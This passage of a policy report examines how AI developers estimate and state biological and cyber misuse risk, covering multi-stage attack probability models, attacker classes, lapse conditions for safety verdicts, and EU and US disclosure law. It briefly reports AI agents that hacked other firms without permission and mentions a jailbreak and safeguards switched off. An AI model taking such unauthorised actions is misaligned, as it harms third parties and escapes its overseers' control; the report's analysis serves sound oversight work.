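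Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can use everything the model can do. They leave out safeguards because determined attackers could get past them, and suggest that later work multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That probability would serve much the same purpose as s. Like Anterola and colleagues, they do not model how defenders would respond, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

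### Chains of stages in biology

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. If an attacker has to complete every stage, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

Each p is the chance that an attacker completes a stage, given that they have completed all the earlier ones. A hypothetical four-stage plot shows how much the risk estimate depends on which stages the AI helps with.

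| | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Release | Whole plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 0.09% |
| AI helps with planning | 95% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 0.14% |
| AI helps in the laboratory | 60% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0.45% |
| AI helps with both | 95% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0.71% |

Even perfect help with planning could not raise the overall chance above 0.15%, because planning was not the main obstacle. Laboratory work has much more room for improvement. A model can therefore score high on written biology questions but change the risk of an attack very little.

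A hard stage offers only limited reassurance, because attackers may have more than one way to acquire or deliver an agent and need only one to work. If one route succeeds 30% of the time and an independent one 20%, someone who can try both succeeds 44% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), so a calculation that includes only one route will understate the risk. The physical barriers may also weaken. Anterola and colleagues cite AI systems that coach people through laboratory work in real time and others that control laboratory robots, and they treat the protection from hard physical stages as temporary.

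A better model is also likely to help at several stages at once. If it multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 at each of four stages, the overall chance rises about fivefold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop of 22 experts, that most current risk calculations treat such changes as independent. Estimating the connections between factors takes a lot of work because five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45.

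Anterola and colleagues decline to estimate the total biological risk. Researchers can check N, P and h against experience to some extent for cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for that. Anterola and colleagues would set a threshold only after experts had estimated the uplift at the hard stages, which no published exercise has yet done to their standard.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of one narrow scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate uses six parameters, including how many people have the skills, how many of them would try, and how many people would die if an epidemic took off. Righetti supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers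 plan the operation. Without further safeguards, the estimated chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000.

In this calculation, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. The 90% range for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, also gave estimates. Their median was 8,000 deaths with AI, again with a very wide range.

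A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found similar proportions. Among its 46 experts, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain abilities. This only mildly supports Righetti's figures, because the two studies define the event differently and neither estimate can be checked against real attacks.

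Forecasts of trial results are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the result of Hong and colleagues' trial. The generalist forecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology, so subject expertise does not guarantee a good estimate. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a major outbreak. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in the laboratory, the likelihood of an outbreak would double. Simply multiplying the probabilities of each condition would make an outbreak caused by the novices in question five times as likely, so the forecasters presumably expect much of the risk to come from other people or other causes.

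### False precision and hidden assumptions

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how detailed such calculations should be. Sceptics argued that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when data are sparse, because small changes in a guess can produce large changes in the result. There is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes against which to check the estimates, as insurers check flood models against records of floods. The estimates are also meant to help prevent the events that would create such a record.

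The published estimates give the sceptics plenty of support. One of Murray and colleagues' nine experts, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a value for an AI-assisted attack that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer however capable the model was supposed to be. Simulation can turn answers like these into a smooth curve, with a mean and an interval, that looks the same as one based on good data. Anterola and colleagues give point values without intervals, and a figure like $67.90 billion is far more precise than anyone's knowledge can justify.

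The case for doing the calculation anyway is that people make these judgements whether or not they write down numbers. A developer that releases a model to the public has implicitly decided that the added harm is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues note that building the calculation can expose assumptions and missing evidence before anyone fills in the numbers. The problem with the two lowest tiers in the cyber example is easy to find because Anterola and colleagues published every input instead of writing only that public access "could cause serious harm".

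Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several calculations with different assumptions. Two of them might give different totals for the damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, and that may be all a developer needs to know. Matching results are weak evidence, though, if the ranking was an input. In the cyber example, open weights have a higher estimated risk than a public API, and a public API a higher one than trusted access, because Anterola and colleagues chose multipliers in that order.

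On balance, the calculation is worth doing, provided that anyone who quotes the total also gives its inputs. The cyber result is more fairly described as "tens of billions of dollars a year, before counting any benefit to defenders, if AI increases criminals' attempts by 10 to 20%" than as "$67.9 billion". With the longer description, a reader who thinks 10 to 20% is wrong knows what to dispute.

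## Writing the claim: statements by attacker class or a single verdict

A developer can state every condition of a misuse-risk claim in a few sentences. The form below covers one type of attacker, so a developer worried about both novices and ransomware gangs fills it in twice. The words in italics are the blanks.

> As of *date*, an attacker with *this training, money, time and group size* who reaches *this version of the model* through *this access route*, with *these tools and this budget* and *these safeguards*, is *this much* more likely to *cause this harm* than the same attacker with *this baseline*. We base this on *this evidence* and are *this confident*. The claim lapses if *this happens*.

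Vague words don't fill these blanks well, because readers can interpret them very differently. In its model report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the uplift for "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons" to be "limited". Such an actor could be a teenager or a government with no weapons programme, and "limited" could mean two percentage points or twenty. A rough probability is also better than "fairly confident", which could mean 60% to one reader and 95% to another.

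### When a claim lapses

Developers rarely fill in the last blank, and events in 2026 show why they should. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many had stopped harmless work. The model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, but any claim based on tests of the June safeguards now needed checking. Less than a month later, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It presumably meant the August version, but the sentence fits the June version equally well.

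A safeguard can also be missing without the public knowing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported on a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months on exchanges with contractors, and Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had published in February. A claim that assumed the filters were on everywhere would have been false for those months, at least for contractors, and nobody outside the company could have corrected it.

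Outsiders can catch some changes in a model's safeguards by repeating the same test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular runs of 542 biology prompts, ranging from ordinary biology to topics the group thinks nobody should get help with. Most models from ten developers behaved much the same between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. This shows that a model's safeguards can change noticeably within a month, though not that the model became more dangerous.

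A developer could name three or four events after which the claim would no longer apply, such as a loosened filter, a new tool, a serious jailbreak or the release of an equally capable open-weight model. It also helps to set a date by which someone will check for them, since people may not notice when a filter is off by mistake.

### A real verdict, rewritten

In the summary of its September model report, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent". CB-2 is the higher of Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds and concerns new kinds of weapon, while the lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. The table shows the form filled in from Anthropic's full statement of the verdict and its account of the expert tests.

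| Field | What Anthropic supplied |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A "well-resourced team", with its money and training described in the company's policy. Time: BLANK |
| Harm | Designing and deploying a new chemical or biological agent that could cause a catastrophe |
| Access route | BLANK |
| Tools and budget | Web search, research tools and extended thinking, with 16 hours for one exercise. Limit on tokens: BLANK |
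| Safeguards | Mostly off, in an earlier helpful-only version |
| Baseline | The same team after recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Results for a team without the model: BLANK |
| Evidence | Expert ratings, a planning exercise and automated tests of biological design |
| Confidence | "Some uncertainty". Probability: BLANK |
| Date | 1 September 2026 |
| Lapses if | BLANK |

Written out, the claim reads, "As of 1 September 2026, a well-resourced team that has web search, research tools and Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards mostly off would still need one of the few world-leading specialists to design and deploy a new weapon capable of catastrophe. We base this on expert ratings, a planning exercise and automated design tests, and are somewhat uncertain about it. We have not specified how long the team has, how it accesses the model, how many tokens it can use or what would change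 our minds."

This verdict is good by current standards and gives at least some information for most of the fields. It doesn't specify the access route, but that matters less here because a model that lacks an ability with its safeguards off will usually lack it in a guarded app too. The omission would matter if an attacker could fine-tune the model on specialist data.

The missing lapse condition is more serious. Anthropic noted that no expert had yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading expert, the top score on its scale. One natural condition would be that several experts give a model that score. A single top score would not be enough, because the chemists' ratings of the same model varied widely.

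Two months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 also fell below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what result would have led to the opposite verdict. In the passages he quotes, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports the verdict. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released only seven weeks earlier. If Anthropic had said in advance that a feasibility score of 6, or a saving of 30 days, would cross the threshold, readers could see how close the model came. Mowshowitz also doubts that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

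### OpenAI's "treated as High"

A developer can issue a verdict without settling the factual question behind it. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. It described this as a precaution and wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to GPT-5 the next month.

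That was a sensible way to decide, because proving that a model helps novices could take a large trial and many months, while safeguards on a harmless model mostly just inconvenience some biologists. But readers can't tell from "treated as High" whether OpenAI found that the model helped novices or found no sign of this. The same label covers a model that only just raised concern and one that would triple a novice's chances.

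Labels from different companies are also hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues point out that, for cyberattacks, OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the extra harm compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies assessed it correctly. If a headline calls one company's model "High risk" but not a rival's, the only difference may be in the definitions.

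### Anthropic's two verdicts

Anthropic gives separate verdicts on known and new weapons, and the two thresholds involve different attackers.

| Model | Known weapons, people with basic training | New weapons, expert or well-resourced teams |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Could not rule it out, so applied the safeguards | Ruled out |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Treated as reached | Not reached, but a less clear case than earlier models |
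| Claude Opus 5 (summer 2026) | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Reached, according to the summary | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Presumably treated as reached, like its predecessors | Not reached |

The left-hand column began with Opus 4, when Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave this kind of help. Anthropic has treated its leading models as giving it ever since. In the body of the Mythos 5.1 report, Anthropic admits that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold". The automated tests suggest that Mythos 5.1 does. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on a virology exam on which experts average 0.221. But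 it met all the criteria for getting DNA orders past screening for only one of ten viruses, and Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real success. The doubt is reasonable, given how little good exam scores helped novices at the laboratory bench.

The right-hand column is less consistent than it looks. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the higher threshold, but also that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true because, since the rewording in May, significant help is no longer enough to reach the threshold. Mythos 5 might well have reached it under the old wording. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, notes that Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification. That description is defensible if Anthropic never applied the old wording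 literally, and its earlier admission that many models already met that wording suggests it didn't. Still, a reader who compares "not reached" in 2025 with "not reached" in late 2026 is comparing verdicts based on different written criteria.

### From model report to headline

The June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how a verdict changes as people shorten it. The table compares the model report with the opening of Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and the headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

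| Condition | Model report | Opening of the launch post | TechSpot's headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People with basic training, and well-resourced groups | Missing | Missing |
| Harm | Known weapons, new weapons and cyberattacks | "Serious damage" in areas like cybersecurity | "Cybersecurity concerns" |
| Version | One model with two sets of safeguards | The same | Two names, with no sign that they are one model |
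| Safeguards | Filters on Fable 5, some of them lifted for Mythos 5 | An older model answers queries on some topics | Mythos is "restricted" |
| Confidence | Less sure than before about new weapons | Missing | Missing |

The attacker and the level of confidence were the first details dropped from the claim, before any journalist was involved. The only remaining reference to biology was the phrase "areas like". The launch post kept the most useful fact for an ordinary reader, that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model and differ only in their safeguards. A jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend both within weeks, but anyone who read just the headline could conclude that Anthropic had released a safe model and held back a dangerous one.

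The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* did better, mentioning Fable 5's extra precautions and Anthropic's warning that they are imperfect. TechSpot had little room in a headline to define a well-resourced team, but a developer doesn't have that excuse in its own launch post. The only sentence on misuse in the summary at the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model comes with the safeguards developed for Anthropic's most capable models. The model report published the same day specifies the kind of weapon and gives both verdicts.

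A claim can lose its conditions even within one document. In the body of the Mythos 5.1 report, the lower threshold concerns models that *significantly* help people create or obtain a weapon *and deploy it*, and Anthropic writes that the model "may cross" it. In the summary, the model has the capability, which means it could *meaningfully* help someone *synthesize* a known weapon. The summary is more certain, and the task it describes is easier because it leaves out deployment. These changes made the model sound more dangerous than the evidence showed, so a company can drop conditions even when it isn't trying to reassure anyone.

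A short claim can still include these details. Anthropic (2026) summarises its model reports for general readers on its Transparency Hub. It says it treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a model that could greatly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and that it chose the safeguards accordingly. Readers need no technical knowledge to follow this, and it still covers the attacker, the harm, the safeguards and the fact that the company is taking a precaution. A developer could write a sentence like that first, then use it unchanged in the model report's summary and the launch post.

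### One verdict or several

The main argument for a single verdict is that it leads to action. A company has to decide whether to turn on a filter, and a table of uplift by attacker leaves that decision open. If crossing a threshold automatically triggers safeguards, managers under pressure to launch have less room to argue. Model reports can also be long (Mowshowitz, who reads them closely, calls Anthropic's "giant doorstops"), while a single verdict is easy to remember and report.

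OpenAI's precaution in 2025 supports the first part of this argument, since the label brought in the safeguards without anyone having to prove that a novice would succeed. Anthropic's recent releases support it less well. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and judged that none had reached the higher one. Yet it gave Opus 5.5 wider biological safeguards, which also restrict some legitimate research, and gave the other two narrower ones. The reason was presumably a difference in capability below the higher threshold, which neither verdict reflects. The decision looks sensible, but Anthropic could not have chosen the safeguards from the thresholds alone.

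A verdict also loses its value once every new model gets it. Haiku 5.5 scored below Opus 5 on the automated tests for known weapons. Anthropic tested it without human experts or participants because it was not at the frontier. Yet it has the same CB-1 label as Mythos 5.1. A reader can learn from the label that safeguards are needed, but almost nothing about which model would help a novice more.

Verdicts by attacker class can show who gains, and the Mythos 5.1 evidence would fit into four lines:

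- Someone with basic training who wants a known weapon may gain significantly. The evidence is two automated tests above Anthropic's marks for notable ability and one below.
- Biologists save meaningful time, according to their median rating. Chemists disagree with each other.
- A well-resourced team developing a new weapon gets help but would still need a rare specialist.
- State programmes: not assessed.

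Anthropic's pair of verdicts covers a novice with a known weapon and a well-funded team with a new one, but leaves out the second line, a trained team making a known weapon. That may be the most worrying combination, because the team can spot the model's mistakes and the weapon is already known to work. Without a verdict on such teams, readers can't tell whether the model helps them.

Giving a separate verdict for each attacker class also has drawbacks. A marketing department can quote the most reassuring verdict and drop the rest. Each verdict needs its own evidence, and a developer that splits the same 30 participants among three attacker classes will learn little about any of them. The verdicts also look equally well supported when they aren't. In the list above, the first relies on automated tests and the second on the opinions of a few experts, and neither measures uplift.

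Both kinds of statement are worth publishing, as long as the developer keeps them separate. One sentence gives the decision, such as "We are applying our wider biological safeguards." The lines for each attacker class give the findings, including which attackers nobody tested. This would also fix the problem with "treated as High", because readers could see that the company had decided on safeguards but had not reached a conclusion about novices. For a minor update to an old model, the decision and a link to the previous findings would be enough, provided those findings name an attacker.

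### What to publish and what to restrict

A detailed description of an attacker and a plot could help someone carry it out. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is an attempt by an industry body to deal with this. It sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, who took part, models tested, main findings, limitations |
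| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Only those responsible for the safeguards | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

The Forum would keep the full threat model mostly private if the potential harm is very high. The STREAM standard seems to require the opposite. McCaslin and colleagues want the public report to explain which threat model each test relates to, including the attacker and how they would misuse the model.

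The conflict is smaller than it looks, because "fully specified" covers two kinds of detail. The first describes the attackers, including their training, budget, time and numbers. A would-be attacker learns nothing useful from reading that a developer worried about graduates with $15,000. The second describes the plot, and could help an attacker by revealing which agent to use, where to get it, which step usually fails and how to get past it. STREAM's own example describes the attackers but gives only a class of agent for the plot.

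A developer can therefore publish every field of the claim form and restrict the detail behind some of them. The harm field can read "a known agent capable of mass casualties" while a government institute sees the agent's name. For tools and budget, the Forum suggests that developers might publish how many hours they spent getting the most out of a model and share the techniques only with trusted readers. If the restricted detail affects the verdict, the independent statement that STREAM recommends should confirm that the public description of the attacker matches the private one. Otherwise, a developer could test a weak attacker and describe a stronger one.

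Some findings can be risky to publish even in general terms. The statement "Trained biologists gain a great deal from this model" might attract trained biologists with bad intentions, especially if anyone can download the weights. The Forum calls this an attention hazard and lets the tier depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that a developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. It also reports that some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, so that outsiders can check the claim.

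The experts have a strong case, because "no meaningful uplift" is that sort of claim and people take reassurance from it. But if developers give details only when the results are good, readers will learn to treat a vague report as a warning, and withholding details will no longer hide bad results. It would be safer to publish the same fields whatever the result. When a finding is too dangerous to release, the developer can delay it until safeguards are in place. The Forum already suggests a similar delay for specific weaknesses, which developers could share more widely after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months.

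## What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union (EU) and California both require developers who release advanced models there to report on the models' risks, but neither requires them to tell the public which attacker they had in mind. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice send a regulator a report covering most of the conditions of a misuse-risk claim, but they can publish only a short summary, and sometimes nothing. California's law makes the report public but requires much less detail.

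### What the EU's regulator receives

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't specify what a report on misuse should contain.

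The Safety and Security chapter of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), which independent experts drafted, commits companies that sign the Code to reporting on each covered model. They must send this Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model goes on the market. The report is separate from the system cards that developers publish, and the company can keep it confidential. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except any that national security law requires.

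Several of the required contents match blanks in the claim form:

- Lapse conditions: Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify why the risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
- Access and surface: Measure 7.1 requires a description of each version on the market and how the safeguards differ between them. Measure 7.3 adds the company's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other software.
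- Safeguards: Measure 7.3 requires a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model fully elicited. A company that tested only the guarded product couldn't provide this.
- Evidence: the company must supply all relevant test results, explain how it elicited the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Under Measure 7.6, the company must also update the report when there are reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include new tools, more computing power when the model is used, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. If the company makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

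Under this rule, a developer could need a new assessment before adding web search to a chatbot, a change Anthropic made in March 2025. The examples don't include loosening a filter, but the general test would cover it if the justification depended on that filter. So whether Anthropic's August reduction of Fable 5's biology blocks required an update depends on what the company had told the AI Office about those blocks.

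The Code also sets standards for the tests. It lists human uplift studies among the possible methods and mentions sample size and statistical power as signs of a sound result. It gives at least 20 working days as an example of an appropriate length for most evaluations, not as a fixed minimum. SecureBio had about 15 working days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

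The requirements are weaker on two points. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but according to the web edition of the chapter, Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a single word such as "moderate" is an acceptable estimate. Also, no measure requires companies to state what an attacker could do without the model. The report must compare test scores with human scores where that makes sense, but this doesn't measure uplift. The Code describes biological and cyber risks partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which implies a comparison without specifying a baseline.

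### Attackers named for theft but not for misuse

When the danger is theft, Measure 6.1 of the Code requires each company to specify the threat actors that its security should withstand, including insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines the second group as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who work for several months with a budget of up to €1 million, and who have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This description is more complete than any of the three developers' policies gives of a misuser.

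Nothing equally explicit applies to misuse. The closest provision is Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, which requires testers to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the company's risk scenario. Testers must also match the tools and agent software that people are likely to use with the model. A company must decide who the misuse actors are to meet the first requirement, but the Code doesn't define them the way it defines the thieves, or require the company to list the actors' skills and budget.

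The choice of attacker determines how hard the test has to be. If a company decides that the relevant misuser of its new open-weight model is a lone graduate with $15,000, it could argue that a few days of prompting matches what such a person could do. If it chose a well-funded team like the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, it would need to put serious effort into fine-tuning the model. In either case, the company could say that it had matched the relevant misuse actors.

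A company must develop risk scenarios, model the pathways to harm and describe the results to the AI Office. It would be hard to describe a pathway thoroughly without mentioning who follows it. But the Code requires only "appropriate" scenarios with an appropriate level of detail. A company could therefore write "malicious actors" throughout, as in the Code itself, although the AI Office can ask for more detail.

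This gap results partly from how the Code handles thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition, companies must define their risk tiers by what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks, which describes abilities but no attacker, fits this requirement well. The drafters had a reason, since the Code also requires tiers to be measurable and capabilities are easier to measure. But they defined a thief in a few lines of the glossary, and could have defined a misuser, or instructed companies to do so, just as briefly.

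### A voluntary code and a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, signing lets a company show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which make leading open-weight models. Article 55 still binds non-signatories that offer a covered model in the EU, but they can prove compliance in other ways. The specific duties above, such as stating when a justification would fail, do not automatically apply to them.

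The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August and notes that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents.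 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions, including how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices since the incidents.

These inquiries concern models that acted without permission, not people misusing them. They may still improve misuse reporting, because the same report to the AI Office covers both problems. But the public can't judge how complete those reports are, and the regulator has limited means to check them. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

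An open letter that Uuk summarises makes the related criticism that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include three civil society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as evaluation results. A report that named its attacker, tools and safeguards would help, since a government tester could repeat the test under the same conditions.

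The Code does give outsiders one way to check a model themselves. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing, provided they follow certain rules, and it usually can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. An evaluator could therefore publish the safeguards-off result the company left out. The duty doesn't apply if the model is no riskier than an earlier one the company has assessed.

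### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

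Both kinds of developer must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the contents:

| Who | What the report must contain |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Its website and a way to contact it; the model's release date, languages and types of output; its intended uses; any general restrictions on use |
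| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third parties were involved, and other steps taken under their safety framework |

A system card counts as the report if it includes these items. The items don't include the attacker, the tools or the baseline. "Intended uses" and "restrictions" reveal a little about access, and a summary of the results might mention safeguards, but the law doesn't require developers to disclose which safeguards were on during a test.

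Large developers must also publish the framework itself, including how they define and assess their capability thresholds. This can reveal what kind of attacker a developer has in mind, such as Anthropic's "well-resourced team". But the law appears to allow thresholds that don't specify an attacker.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the duty further by covering only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Phishing and other low-level crimes make up most of the added harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate, but each crime is too small to qualify, and their combined harm doesn't count under the law.

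For weapons, the law covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing them, without specifying who receives it. For cyberattacks, it covers only what a model does "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This seems to exclude a ransomware gang that directs a model at every step, however much the model helps. The 2025 campaign in which attackers used Claude Code is harder to classify, because the model did most of the work but people still had to check its output. A developer could therefore publish a lawful assessment of cyber risk that leaves out uplift to human hackers, even though many readers would expect that uplift to be covered.

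SB 53 also contains something like a baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This effectively compares the model with the internet without AI, which is what the control groups in the human trials had. A developer can't exclude dangerous information on the ground that a rival's open-weight model already provides it. The exclusion applies to information, but a model can also help by correcting a novice's mistakes or writing software. It is unclear how a court would treat that kind of help when the underlying facts are in a textbook.

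### The rule against misleading statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This is the part of the Act that bears most directly on a phrase like "no meaningful uplift". Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, notes that the state's Attorney General enforces the Act through civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small next to the EU's 3% of turnover.

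Suppose a developer tests novices using its model with safeguards on, finds that the model didn't improve their performance, and writes that it "gives attackers no meaningful help with biological weapons". If the developer also has an unpublished test in which trained biologists gained a great deal, the statement looks misleading, and it would be hard for the developer to argue that it acted in good faith. If it never tested biologists, it has a better defence, although a prosecutor could still argue that the novice test was too narrow to make the claim reasonable.

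The rule thus gives developers some reason not to look for bad results and to stay vague, since a vague statement is hard to prove false. But it also gives them a reason to be specific, because "Novices gained nothing measurable with our safeguards on, and we did not test trained biologists" is much harder to attack than a claim without those conditions. Adding the conditions is probably the easiest way for an honest developer to protect itself legally.

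Critics could also use the law's requirement that large developers comply with the frameworks they must publish. If a developer promises in its framework that every risk assessment will name an attacker and a baseline, it is legally required to do so. But a cautious legal department may keep such promises out of the framework for this reason.

Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore learn that a passage was removed, but these descriptions don't show whether the developer left out a type of attacker from the original document.

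### New York and Congress

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced this ban with an approach close to California's, in which large developers publish their safety frameworks and the state can penalise false statements. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

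New York's RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. But faster incident reports don't show which attacker a developer considered before release. The change from a ban on unreasonable risk to a disclosure law may have made that information less available, because a developer that had to defend its release decision would have needed to explain whom it was worried about.

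As of December 2026, Congress had several frontier AI bills before it but had passed none, so these state laws set the main disclosure duties in the US. A federal law could override them or add duties of its own. Under SB 53, California can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, but this option doesn't extend to the transparency report, in which developers must publicly describe their risk assessments.

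### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes some of this material even though the law does not require it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to regular Risk Reports, which explain how its models' abilities, the threats it is worried about and its safeguards relate to one another, and assess the overall risk. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers the company's models together at a given date, so it can include changes since launch and uses that no product announcement mentions.

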